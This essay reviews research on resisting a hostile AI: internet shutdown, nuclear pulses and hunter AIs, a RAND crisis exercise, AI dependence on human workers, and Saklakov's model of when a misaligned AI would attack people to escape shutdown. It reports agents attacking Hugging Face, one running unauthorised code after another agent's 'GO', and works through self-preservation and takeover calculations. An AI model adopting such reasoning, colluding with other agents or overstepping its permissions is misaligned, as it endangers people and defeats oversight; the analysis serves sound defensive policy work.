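Vermeer deliberately considers a hard case, in which a hostile AI has spread, or is likely to spread, around the world, can function without human maintenance and threatens an imminent catastrophe. His findings therefore apply less to an AI that still depends on a few large data centres. He also sets aside attempts to deter or persuade the AI and asks whether each measure would disrupt or defeat it, so a measure that fails his test could still give people leverage.

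One way to shut down the internet would be to interfere with routing, the system by which networks tell one another where to send data. If all the biggest network companies withdrew their routes at once, almost the whole internet would become unreachable. To do this, the American government would have to control nearly all of these companies, and most of them are probably based abroad. Automatic monitoring might also detect and reverse the change, and an AI might find other routes through smaller or private networks.

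Another approach is to disable the directory that converts names such as "rand.org" into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations run its central servers, nine based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. This makes the directory a more practical target than routing. But networks keep their own copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly. People rely on names far more than software does, so the shutdown might harm them more than the AI.

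Governments could also disconnect the internet's physical links. There are more than 1,000 exchange points, the buildings where networks meet, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. But by one estimate, 50 to 70 per cent of all internet traffic in 2016 passed through data centres in a single county in Virginia. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 most important exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most of the world's traffic. Satellites and private cables would still carry some, however, and a more complete disconnection would require thousands of people at hundreds of sites.

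A regional internet shutdown is much easier than a global one. In January 2011 Egypt's government ordered internet providers to disconnect, and most of the country stayed offline for about five days. Vermeer suggests that control of the big American network companies might be enough to isolate the United States from the rest of the world. Isolation could protect a country from copies of the AI abroad, or trap copies inside it, but copies on either side would keep running.

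Even a complete shutdown of the internet would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and delete every copy, and organise this without the internet. Meanwhile, they would lose much of what they use to run payments, emergency services, traffic control and the armed forces. The AI would lose speed and coordination, which might matter a great deal if its copies were building something together, but much less if each could work alone.

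### Exploding nuclear weapons in space

A nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, which can send damaging voltages through wires and electronics on the ground. Vermeer considers this option because a single nuclear-armed country could use it very quickly and affect a wide area.

Covering a large area with a strong pulse would take many weapons. The pulse peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, and a larger bomb does little to increase it. Only about 100,000 square kilometres beneath each explosion, roughly the area of Iceland, would receive more than three-quarters of that. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States at this strength, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. The explosions could not all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs an unknown time to recover after each one, so an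 AI that survived the first ones would have some warning of the rest.

People would need far fewer weapons if they knew which data centres they wanted to hit, but the computers might survive anyway. A windowless building with metal walls reduces the field inside it about tenfold, to perhaps 5,000 volts per metre, and many large data centres are built rather like this. Power lines are more vulnerable than chips because long wires pick up more of the pulse than short ones. The attack might still cut off the AI's electricity, but it would black out everyone else too. According to Vermeer, nobody can know how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

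A pulse might even help an AI with well-protected hardware and its own power supply, because people would have wrecked the computers and communications they needed to fight it. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate. For these reasons Vermeer doubts that a pulse is a viable option, especially if it has to work worldwide. Where people can identify specific targets, he thinks a narrower measure, such as cutting the power to a group of data centres, would probably work better.

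### Using other AI systems

The remaining option in Vermeer's paper is to release AI tools against the hostile AI. One kind, which he calls "digital vermin", would copy itself from computer to computer and use up processing capacity the hostile AI needs. Another, "hunter/killer AI", would look for copies of the hostile AI and delete them. Unlike an internet shutdown, hunter/killer AI could in principle eliminate the hostile AI without cutting people off from one another.

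Nobody has shown that either tool would work. A hunter might need so much independence to keep up with the hostile AI that people could no longer control it, and the restrictions that kept it safe might make it too weak to win. But the hunter's makers could give it whole data centres to run on, an important advantage over a hostile AI that had to steal computing power wherever it could. Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other measures he examines, but he calls them highly speculative.

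The July incident is a modest example of AI helping defenders. Hugging Face used AI to flag the intrusion and then to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. Its investigators first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. They finished the work with GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own computers. Defenders who had not prepared such a model would have lost critical time.

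It is less clear that an AI would reliably stay on the side of the people who deployed it. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to take part in the attack, and some took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. But one agent that had doubts about running unauthorised code went ahead after another wrote "GO" on the message board. A hostile AI might recruit an AI sent to hunt it in the same way, particularly if both were versions of the same model.

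Vermeer suggests combining the measures. People might release AI tools first, since an internet shutdown would cut them off too, then shut down the internet to stop any surviving copies of the hostile AI from spreading, and keep the pulse as a last resort. He doubts that even a combination would be reliable against an AI that had already spread worldwide, and recommends that governments plan together beforehand. They could then take local and national measures at the same time, which would reduce the need for any one country to do something drastic alone.

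### Not knowing who is attacking

All these measures assume that people know an AI is responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, describes an exercise called "Robot Insurgency" in which the participants did not know this at first. RAND ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with a different group of 11 to 14 people each time. About a third of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and most of the others were policy analysts. In each two-hour session, the participants played the senior officials who advise the American president on national security.

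In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems for water and power. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and similar attacks have been reported around the world. The participants have to recommend a response without knowing who did it. In the second turn, a week later, investigators have confirmed that the attackers are AI agents that no one controls. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories. Their motives are unknown, and they do not communicate.

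The participants were slow to respond because they didn't know who the attacker was, and each suspect called for a different response. If it was China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If it was a terrorist group, the participants wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If it was an AI, they wanted rapid Chinese help in locking down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time, and a mistake in either direction might have been disastrous.

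The participants therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested better defending critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised and preparing to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. But all four groups questioned whether the government could shut down selected machines on a large scale. It would need to know which ones were vulnerable and to work with their manufacturers, some of them foreign. Some participants wanted shutdown switches built physically into the machines, because an AI that controlled a machine's software could disable a software switch.

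Even when they knew who the attacker was, in the second turn, many participants thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to an AI that had spread so far. Participants in one group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised ordinary telecommunications, so governments would struggle even to coordinate. Participants also wanted to understand the AI's motives and find a way to communicate with it, both of which they would have needed in order to bargain.

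An exercise like this shows what experienced officials and analysts found they were missing when they had to choose, but it cannot show whether a shutdown would succeed, because its designers decided in advance how far the AI had spread. The participants' difficulty identifying the attacker looks realistic in light of the Hugging Face incident. Hugging Face recognised within days that it was dealing with an autonomous AI, but did not know whose it was until the operator came forward. It might have waited much longer to find out if the operator had kept quiet or the agents had been running on stolen hardware.

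Senior officials have also begun to practise for an AI crisis by playing cabinet members in exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, which Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*.

### Would an AI believe the threat?

Suppose people threaten to destroy 30 per cent of an AI's resources, and the AI thinks there is only a 5 per cent chance that they will succeed. The 5 per cent might come from a 50 per cent chance that they would try and a 10 per cent chance that the attempt would work. The AI's expected loss is 1.5 per cent of its resources, so the threat weighs as much as a certain loss of that size. A threat to destroy just 2 per cent would weigh more if the AI thought there was a 90 per cent chance that people would succeed, because the expected loss would be 1.8 per cent.

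These small figures could still affect what the AI would grant. In the earlier example, letting people live took 0.01 per cent of what the AI wanted, freedom another 1 per cent and a decent share of electricity 10 per cent. An AI that was certain of winning but expected fighting to lose it 1.5 per cent would grant life and freedom rather than fight, but would refuse the electricity. If it put the chance that the threat was real at 1 per cent instead of 5 per cent, its expected loss would be 0.3 per cent, and it would grant only life.

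The most obvious reason to doubt a threat is that people would harm themselves by carrying it out, so it is hard to believe when less than survival is at stake. An AI could exploit this by moving gradually, perhaps taking over one more port or section of the grid each year, so that no single loss seemed worth a blackout. People's threats would be more believable if they could answer a small encroachment with a small measure, such as cutting off a single data centre for a week.

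Human threats to retaliate might also be more believable because people are not perfectly rational. People sometimes take revenge even when they stand to lose more than they could hope to gain. An AI that had learned from human history would know this, and might hesitate to provoke even a government that had little to gain by retaliating.

Rules can make a response more certain. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the relevant activity after the most serious alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The AI can no longer count on managers delaying the decision, because the default is to pause. OpenAI eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems, which would make the response even more certain. A similar rule for a national power grid would be much riskier, since a false alarm could cut off electricity to millions of people.

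*Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, a forum post, treats kill switches as a source of democratic leverage. But companies and governments hold most of the switches, and they may not want what the public wants. A company might keep a dangerous system running because its competitors were doing the same, and a government might do so because it feared falling behind another country.

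Division among countries weakens the threat to shut an AI down completely more than the threat to shut down part of it. Suppose an AI's compute is spread equally among three countries, and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of shutting down its share. The chance that all three do so is only 12.5 per cent, but the chance that at least one does is 87.5 per cent, and on average the AI would lose half its compute. In practice, the decisions would not be independent. Each government might hold back in the hope that the others would act, or one government's action might encourage the rest. An AI could also offer one country wealth or protection in return for keeping its data centres open.

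Some people would take the AI's side without any such offer, perhaps because they owned shares in the company that ran it, believed that switching it off would be wrong, or trusted it more than they trusted their own government. Hume thought that the weaker party could gain by dividing the stronger, and an AI still weaker than humanity could try this. A single sympathiser with suitable computers could hide a copy of the AI and so defeat an attempt to delete every copy. But people could still shut down most of the AI's compute despite thousands of sympathisers, provided none of them controlled the largest sites.

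Participants in the RAND exercise disagreed about how much to involve the public, even against an AI that had already attacked. Some thought civilians might need to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others warned that they could wreck equipment the country needed to recover. Such disagreement would give an AI reason to question how united the human response would be.

Growing dependence on AI weakens the threat further. If hospitals used AI to schedule operations and grid operators used it to balance supply with demand, switching it off would endanger people's lives even if the AI did nothing in return. Suppose a month without AI would reduce a country's output by 1 per cent today and by 30 per cent after a decade of handing over work to it. The government could still switch AI off at the end of the decade, but it would have a much stronger reason not to. Investigators who relied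 on AI to find a hostile system would also lose that help in a general shutdown.

A country can depend less on AI by keeping other ways to do essential work. Smith and colleagues report that their participants wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, as well as communications that an AI could not compromise, to get people through an attack. Backups would also make a threat to shut down AI more believable, even without new weapons. If an AI thought there was a 5 per cent chance that people would carry out a threat to destroy 30 per cent of its resources, its expected loss would be 1.5 per cent of those resources. If backups raised that chance to 20 per cent, its expected loss would rise to 6 per cent.

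## Does AI need people to keep its machines running?

People could also hurt an AI by stopping work. Data centres need technicians, power stations need operators, and both need spare parts that other people make. If an AI killed all these people, its chips would keep running only until something important broke or the fuel ran out. An AI might spare people because it needed them, even if their weapons were no threat to it.

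Being useful would protect workers even if they would never strike. But to get anything more than survival, they would need leverage, which they would have only if they could credibly refuse to work.

### From ore to a working chip

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, outlines the supply chain in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. It starts at specialised mines that produce very pure quartz. Factories turn the quartz into silicon wafers, and lithography machines help turn the wafers into chips by printing patterns on them with light. The chips then need a building and a source of power, and somebody has to maintain both.

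People still work at every stage. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives some less obvious examples in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, his 2026 debate with Cotra in the magazine Asterisk. People have to climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables and move through crawl spaces to connect them. A machine may do 99 per cent of a job, but it still needs a person nearby for the rest.

Even highly automated chip factories need a lot of people. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the leading AI chips, has 83,825 employees, up from 51,000 at the end of 2019, according to TweakTown's *TSMC has 24 semiconductor fabs under construction worldwide*. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Increasing Roles For Robotics In Fabs*, the robots in these factories are good at specific, repetitive tasks, but robots that can switch between roles are not yet available. STMicroelectronics,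 a European chipmaker, plans to use more than 100 humanoid robots in its older factories for routine and physically demanding work. The company will also retrain workers for more specialised roles, according to 3DTested's *STMicro to deploy humanoid robots to its legacy fabs in Europe*, so it evidently still expects to need them.

How soon a strike would affect an AI depends on who walked out. If power-station crews did, the AI might lose electricity within hours or days. If data-centre technicians did, it would probably lose computing capacity gradually as parts failed. A strike at a chip factory would not affect the chips already in use, which might last for years, and a strike at a quartz mine would have no effect until stockpiles ran out. An AI that wanted to grow would have reason to worry about all of these strikes, but one that only wanted to keep running for another year would mainly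 have to worry about a strike at the power stations.

### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra calls AI self-sufficient if a population of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power plants and robots that support it, could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Such a population would have to repair and eventually replace everything it ran on. More efficient software might let it run more copies on the same chips for a while, but it would eventually have to build more hardware. Over the longer run, it would also have to find new materials and sources of power, cope with its own pollution, and protect itself from dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

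The definition depends on both what AI could do and what people have handed over to it. An AI might be able to run a power station with robots, but if people died without having given it the robots, it could still lose its electricity. Cotra expects companies to automate their own production within a couple of years of AI becoming capable of it.

An AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would eventually destroy itself too. But it wouldn't need to be self-sufficient to rule over people. Cotra points out that AI systems might take over the world while they still needed people for important physical tasks.

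In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra distinguishes three degrees of independence from human labour. An industry reaches "adequacy" when machines could produce something, however little, without people. It reaches "parity" when removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would increase output. Cotra thinks every major industry is still below adequacy. Modern farms have far better machines than medieval ones, but they would still produce nothing without people.

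People would therefore still be useful for some time after AI became self-sufficient. If an AI could barely run its factories alone, killing everyone might reduce its output by 95 per cent. That would be a strong reason to wait, at least for an AI that was in a hurry or had rivals. But an AI that had no rivals, could rebuild in thirty years and cared equally about each of the next million years would lose only a tiny part of what it hoped to achieve.

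### How soon could machines do without people?

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI could exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten. Lee puts the chance of it existing within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it will never happen.

Part of their disagreement is about robot bodies. Lee thinks the human hand is far better than any current robot's because it has so many touch sensors and moves so precisely. Robots can dance, which many people find hard, but they struggle to pick something up without crushing it. Cotra suspects that the software controlling robots is a bigger problem than their bodies. If she is right, better software could make thousands of existing robots useful.

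Robots may not need better hands. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentions the suggestion that robots could make up for a poor sense of touch with other sensors, just as self-driving cars supplement cameras with lidar and radar. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks, perhaps after someone redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, notes that the robotics company Physical Intelligence has already done high-precision tasks with simple grippers.

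Lee's argument about repair is stronger. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. If a robot breaks down after every seven days of work, and another robot takes one day to repair it, including making the parts, a seventh of all the robots' work goes on repairs. If the repair takes seven days, the robots can do nothing except repair one another, however many there are.

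Lee bases his caution partly on machines that seemed nearly ready and then spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he saw small delivery robots working well on a university campus and expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Waymo's self-driving cars could handle 99 per cent of situations about ten years ago, and nobody could predict how long reaching 99.99 per cent would take. These examples show that a working prototype is not enough for a machine to spread quickly. But both machines had to earn a profit, and the cars also needed approval from regulators. An AI that already controlled the economy might not care about profit or approval.

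### How many robots are there?

Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. Cotra asks whether people should extrapolate once production of a good robot is doubling every year. Lee agrees that manufacturing costs fall quite predictably after production takes off, but thinks nobody can predict when robots will become reliable enough for that.

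The number of humanoid robots is already rising quickly. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025 and that production had been doubling every six months. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 13,000 were shipped that year. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) puts shipments in the first half of 2026 at about 19,100, up from 5,100 in the first half of 2025. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives more than 22,000 for the first half of 2026.

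It is less clear what these robots do. TechNode reports that more than 70 per cent went to industrial and commercial uses. Counterpoint Research says that more than 60 per cent were for entertainment, performance, research or data collection, with 13 per cent for manufacturing and 5 per cent for warehousing and logistics. The two may classify similar robots differently, since a robot that dances in a shopping centre could count as either entertainment or commercial. Denain and Rivière agree that most current humanoids can't do much useful work and warn against treating their growth as a reliable trend.

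Lee said in the debate that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Shipments nearly quadrupled in a year, which is some evidence of this. But the total is still tiny, and sales of robots for shows and experiments are weak evidence about whether robots could keep a power station running.

If demand for humanoid robots suddenly became enormous, the supply of parts would limit production. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, which are gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb, and Denain and Rivière calculate that the world makes enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Building a new factory takes six to nine months at best in China, and usually more than two years in most Western countries. If the surge began at the end of 2027, they think production could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of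 2030.

Robots built at a rate of 10 million a year could replace 30 million workers in three years, provided each robot did one person's work and none wore out. But if each robot lasted only two years, there would never be more than 20 million in use. A robot that could work day and night might do the work of several people, but it would probably wear out sooner.

Denain and Rivière assume that people still run the factories, and they mostly leave out the effect of robots building more robots. *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that fully automated factories directed by advanced AI could double the number of robots roughly once a year with existing physical technology. At that rate, a million robots would become 32 million in five years. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar figure for the output of a fully automated economy. But both estimates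 assume robots that can already do all the necessary work, and Lee doubts that such robots will exist soon.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

An AI with enough robots might still not know how to use them. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because so much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, held by skilled people but not written down. For example, a technician in Taiwan may know that a particular machine needs unusual settings to avoid a fault.

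Cotra answers that companies could train AI on these tasks, since automating them would be profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee doubts the first point because he isn't sure that replacing the workers would make a chip factory much faster. But he agrees that building more factories would be profitable, and TweakTown reports that TSMC has had trouble finding suitable workers in Japan and the United States. Chipmakers therefore have a good reason to try to capture what their experts know.

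They have less reason to do it for every obscure supplier. Collier raises this problem, and Cotra replies that general-purpose robots would probably learn many kinds of physical work at around the same time, as language models learned to write essays, write code and answer history questions. Her second answer also has a timing problem if people are already dead, because an AI learning by trial and error needs electricity while it learns. It would have to master the power supply before it could take its time learning anything else.

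### Routes without humanoid robots

Factories already use many robots that look nothing like people. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025) counts 542,000 industrial robots installed in 2024, more than twice as many as ten years earlier. Lee expects specialised machines like these to remain cheaper than humanoids for most work. But he thinks people will remain essential, because hiring someone to carry parts to a robot is easier than building a robot that can fetch its own. On this view, machines could do 95 or even 99 per cent of the work without AI becoming self-sufficient.

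Cotra puts some weight on the much stranger possibility that very intelligent AI systems might direct people and robots in laboratory research until they had designed tiny, partly biological machines that could copy themselves. The AI systems could then skip most of the existing industrial chain. Bacteria show that something very small can reproduce within hours, but not that it could build a data centre. Lee thinks developing such machines might take decades of work on a new kind of technology. He compares the human body to a bird, since engineers can build aeroplanes but not a machine that is as efficient as a bird and can land on a branch.

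This disagreement depends on how quickly an AI far more intelligent than people could invent things, so nobody can test it by counting robots. A shortage of robots therefore does not guarantee safety, because the AI might be getting close to independence in a biology laboratory while people were watching the production of humanoid robots.

### Would the AI need everyone?

An AI might need only some people long before it could do without people altogether. Cotra describes a population of AI systems that relies on a thousand people for unskilled physical work, while millions of robots do everything else. The people wear head-mounted cameras and earpieces that carry the AI's instructions. Cotra finds it plausible that thousands of people would be enough.

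Lee thinks such a society might be possible a decade or more before robots could replace people entirely, but would need far more workers, perhaps tens of millions. Those workers couldn't all live in one town, because the jobs that machines can't finish are spread around the world. If the AI needs something from a mine in Chile, it needs a person at that mine. Cotra guesses that AI depends on tens of millions of people today, but nobody has worked out the real number.

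Even if an AI needed ten million workers, Lee's larger figure, its need for labour would give it a reason to spare only about one person in 800. Those workers would also need farmers, doctors and children to replace them, but if each worker needed four other people, the total would be 50 million, still less than 1 per cent of the world's population.

However, an AI might find it hard to kill most people but keep the workers it needed. A pathogen might kill those workers too, unless the AI could vaccinate them secretly. The AI might also not know which people it needed. Cotra expects a period in which people do odd jobs throughout the supply chain and nobody can tell how replaceable they are. If keeping an unnecessary technician alive took few resources and killing a necessary one could stop a chip factory, a cautious AI would spare far more people than it turned out to need.

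The workers might also protect others by caring about them. In Cohen's version of contractarianism, Bob's dog is safe because Bob cares about it and Jane wants an agreement with Bob. Power-station crews might similarly refuse to work for an AI that had killed their families, or strangers in another country. But this would protect other people only if the crews could keep refusing.

### Alive but not free

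Needing people's labour gives an AI a reason to keep them alive, but not to set them free. Slave owners relied on their slaves' labour and still kept them enslaved. An AI could house its workers beside the machines, feed them as long as they worked and decide how many children they had.

People's labour gives them more bargaining power the less of it an AI could get by force. Suppose an AI is certain to win a war but would lose 5 per cent of its resources in the fighting. If it then killed everyone and its output fell by 90 per cent, it would have only 9.5 per cent of what it could have produced at peace, so it would concede up to 90.5 per cent to avoid war. If it could instead force the survivors to work and keep output at 80 per cent, it would have 76 per cent and would concede at most 24 per cent. If forced labour kept output at just 30 per cent, it would concede up to 71.5 per cent.

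Human labour might be more valuable for a time than it is now. *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that AI would learn to direct human workers before it had robots to replace them. Better instructions might double each worker's output, better management might triple firms' output, and people who had lost office jobs might double the number of manual workers. Together, these changes would raise physical output about tenfold. The AI would then have a lot to lose from a strike, but it would also have a strong motive to prevent one.

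### Could the workers refuse together?

The political scientist Gene Sharp made the best-known case for the power of refusal. In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, Sharp (1990) argues that rulers have no power of their own and depend on other people for authority, labour, skills, habits of obedience, material resources and the means to punish. If enough workers stop work, officials ignore instructions and soldiers refuse to fire, the ruler becomes an ordinary person. Force doesn't remove this dependence, because a ruler needs police to punish strikers and the police can refuse too.

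An AI would depend on people for fewer of these things. It would have its own skills, it could watch workers through their cameras without informers, and it might punish them with armed drones instead of human enforcers who might sympathize with them. If people still repaired the drones, Sharp's point would apply to the repair crews. Once robots did the repairs, workers would lose one of the best hopes of unarmed movements, which is that the enforcers will change sides.

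Sharp also argues that punishment works only if people fear it enough to obey. Soldiers, for example, often hold their positions under fire. Workers would have little reason to help an AI build robots if they expected it to kill them as soon as it had enough. But the workers would have to act together. Sharp writes that people with no organisations of their own "can be dealt with one by one" by a united ruler. An AI that controlled the phone network could make organising very difficult.

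Brian Martin, a sympathetic critic, thinks Sharp leaves out much of what keeps people at work (*Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, 1989). He points out that status, pay, gender and ethnicity divide workers, that a regime can win some of them over with favours, and that an employer can often find replacements. He adds that communities resist better when they can feed and shelter themselves and talk to one another directly, for example by telephone or short-wave radio. Workers who got their food from automated farms and their news from the AI would have neither advantage.

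Replacements would become easier to find as the AI needed fewer people. It would need one willing person in every 100 to fill 80 million jobs, but only one in every 8 million to fill 1,000, and it could offer each of those 1,000 a life of luxury. Cotra makes the related point about takeover that once AI needs only hundreds or thousands of people, a few willing defectors or people it has coerced might be enough.

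Workers with rare skills would have more power to resist. If only forty people could repair a certain lithography machine, the AI couldn't easily replace them, and it might not be able to tell whether they were working slowly on purpose. A labourer who follows instructions through an earpiece has neither advantage, because the AI already knows how to do the job. So AI would weaken strikes by learning what skilled workers know, even before it had robots to replace them.

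The most valuable work people could withhold might be building the robots. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 construction workers and then 40,000 to 120,000 factory staff. A strike by these workers could delay self-sufficient AI and keep everyone else useful for longer. But if people were handing over control voluntarily, the robot factory would probably look like any other employer, with decent wages and a human manager. Martin observes that Sharp's theory works best when there is an obvious oppressor, and these workers might not see one until the robots were finished.

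## Does the power to resist protect people or make them a target?

If technicians can cut an AI's electricity, it has a reason not to attack people. But they could also cut the power if it left them alone, and removing everyone able to switch it off would let it pursue its goals undisturbed. The ability that is supposed to protect people might therefore be the reason an AI kills them, just as Hobbes thought fear of others gives people a motive to strike first.

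Whether this objection succeeds depends on how an AI's prospects under human control compare with its prospects in a war.

### A model of the decision to attack

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) makes this comparison for a misaligned AI that gives human lives no weight. The AI gets a reward *r*, which measures how well it is achieving its goals, for each time step it keeps running. A step could be a day or a month. In the main example, the AI values each step's reward at 99 per cent of the previous step's. While it complies with people, there is a 1 per cent chance in each step that they will shut it down for good.

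The expected reward from complying is therefore multiplied by 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9801, with every step. The total over all steps is *r*/(1 − 0.9801), or about 50.25*r*. If the AI attacks, it gets no reward during that step and suffers a one-off loss *C* from the fighting. Afterwards nobody can shut it down, so its later rewards add up to 0.99*r*/(1 − 0.99), or 99*r*. Attacking therefore yields 99*r* − *C*, which is more than complying yields if *C* is less than about 48.75*r*.

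Saklakov's AI would give up almost half of what it could gain from a takeover to remove a 1 per cent risk of being shut down at each step. In the bargaining model, an AI that was certain to win would still spare people if fighting would destroy more than a ten-thousandth of the resources. The results differ so much because a settlement in the bargaining model gives the AI a secure share of the resources, whereas Saklakov's AI remains at risk for as long as it complies and has only a 37 per cent chance of still running after 100 steps.

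A less patient AI has less reason to fight. If it valued each step's reward at 90 per cent of the one before and faced a 10 per cent chance of shutdown, it would attack only if the cost of fighting was below about 3.74*r*. With a 1 per cent chance of shutdown, an AI that valued each step's reward at less than about 91 per cent of the one before would not attack even if that cost were zero.

Saklakov concludes that a far-sighted misaligned AI will almost inevitably have an incentive to remove people's ability to shut it down. This conclusion is too strong because it relies on two assumptions that favour attack: that the AI's losses from attacking stay below the limit, even though the purpose of human resistance is to increase them, and that the takeover always succeeds.

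### When an attack might fail

Saklakov notes that an AI might have no incentive to attack if human controls made success unlikely, but does not calculate how unlikely. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, uses the same numbers but assumes that a failed attack leaves the AI with nothing and that attacking has no other drawback. If the chance of success is *q*, attacking is worth 99*qr*. This exceeds the 50.25*r* from complying only if *q* is greater than 50.25/99, or about 51 per cent.

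The required chance of success depends heavily on how people treat an AI that has not attacked them.

| Chance of shutdown per step if the AI complies | Value of complying | Most the AI would pay for a takeover that was certain to succeed | Chance of success above which a free attack pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.2*r* | 89.8*r* | 9% |
| 1% | 50.25*r* | 48.75*r* | 51% |
| 0.1% | 91*r* | 8*r* | 92% |
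| 0 | 100*r* | It would not attack | It would not attack |

An AI with a 60 per cent chance of winning would attack people who had a 1 per cent chance per step of shutting it down, but not people who had a 0.1 per cent chance. If fighting also caused the AI losses, then at a 1 per cent chance of shutdown per step, an AI that was certain to win would accept losses of up to 48.75*r*, while one with a 60 per cent chance of winning would accept only about 9*r*.

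The power to defeat an attack deters an AI by lowering its chance of success. But if people are ready to shut down an AI that has not attacked, peace is worth less to it, and it has more reason to attack. The same off switch can have either effect, depending on when people would use it.

In the last row of the table, giving up the switch makes people safe only because Saklakov's AI gets the same reward per step before and after a takeover, so its only reason to attack is to protect itself. A real AI might also want the land and electricity that people use. If a takeover would double its reward, a successful attack would be worth 198*r*. Even an AI that nobody would ever shut down, for which peace was worth 100*r*, would then attack if its chance of success was above about 51 per cent. Its chance against people who could not defend themselves would be much higher than that.

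### Making restraint and defence work together

In a nuclear standoff, each side holds back because it expects the other to retaliate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper about the race between AI developers, uses this case for comparison. A first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than [*I* + (1 − π)*D*]/π, where π is the probability that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, *I* is the cost of launching it and *D* is the damage it brings if it fails. With a launch cost of 1 and damage of 100, the prize would have to be worth more than about 12 if the strike had a 90 per cent chance of working, and more than 910 if it had a 10 per cent chance.

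People could apply part of this logic by making sure some of their defences would survive an AI's first move. For example, crews at remote power stations might keep manual controls that no network could reach. But according to the paper, the race between developers has no equivalent of a second strike, because whoever won would dominate completely. An AI that could overwhelm people everywhere at once would likewise face no second strike, so manual controls would deter it very little.

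The threat of retaliation also has limits as a deterrent. Salib and Goldstein point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that it will not deter an AI that already expects people to shut it down, because they cannot make it worse off than that. To have something to lose, the AI must expect a reasonably good future if it behaves. Schelling thought every threat needed this assurance, and the need for it gives people a selfish reason to treat a compliant AI well.

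Companies now routinely replace their models. If a step is a month and a company retires each model after a year on average, the chance of shutdown is about 8 per cent per step. A model with goals of its own would then gain from a free attack with only an 11 per cent chance of success. It would have less reason to attack if its successor shared its goals. Retraining might threaten it as much as deletion, because it would stop pursuing its current goals.

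Temporary measures would provoke an AI much less than permanent ones. If there were a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm each month, and each false alarm led to permanent shutdown, complying would be worth 50.25*r* to the AI. If each led only to a week's pause, complying would be worth about 99.75*r*, which is more than the 99*r* from a takeover that was certain to succeed without loss. OpenAI's rule that staff should pause the relevant activity after the most serious alerts is therefore less provocative than a rule that they should delete the model, provided the pause ends.

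The number of people with access to the switch matters too. If ten governments could each shut the AI down, and each had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of doing so in any step, the total chance would be about 1 per cent per step. The AI would then attack with a 51 per cent chance of winning, rather than waiting for 92 per cent, even though each government was restrained. One nervous government could raise the total chance of a shutdown enough to provoke an attack, even if the other nine stayed restrained.

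In practice, restraint can weaken defence, because people who wait for proof that an AI is hostile give it time to copy itself and prepare. Suppose that a policy of shutting down suspicious systems quickly gives a compliant AI a 1 per cent risk of being shut down and holds its chance of winning a war to 40 per cent. The AI does not attack, because it would need a 51 per cent chance of winning. If a more patient policy cuts the risk to 0.1 per cent but lets the AI's chance of winning rise to 95 per cent, it does attack, because it needs only 92 per cent. The patient policy provokes the AI less but leaves people worse off.

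Better detection would ease this conflict, since people who could reliably recognise an attack early could leave every other system alone. OpenAI's delay in recognising its own agents' attack on Hugging Face showed that people are not close to that. Saklakov also argues that working out whether an AI would gain by attacking means solving a planning problem that is intractable in general. People might still find good evidence about a particular system, but they probably could not prove it safe.

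### Why both sides might strike first

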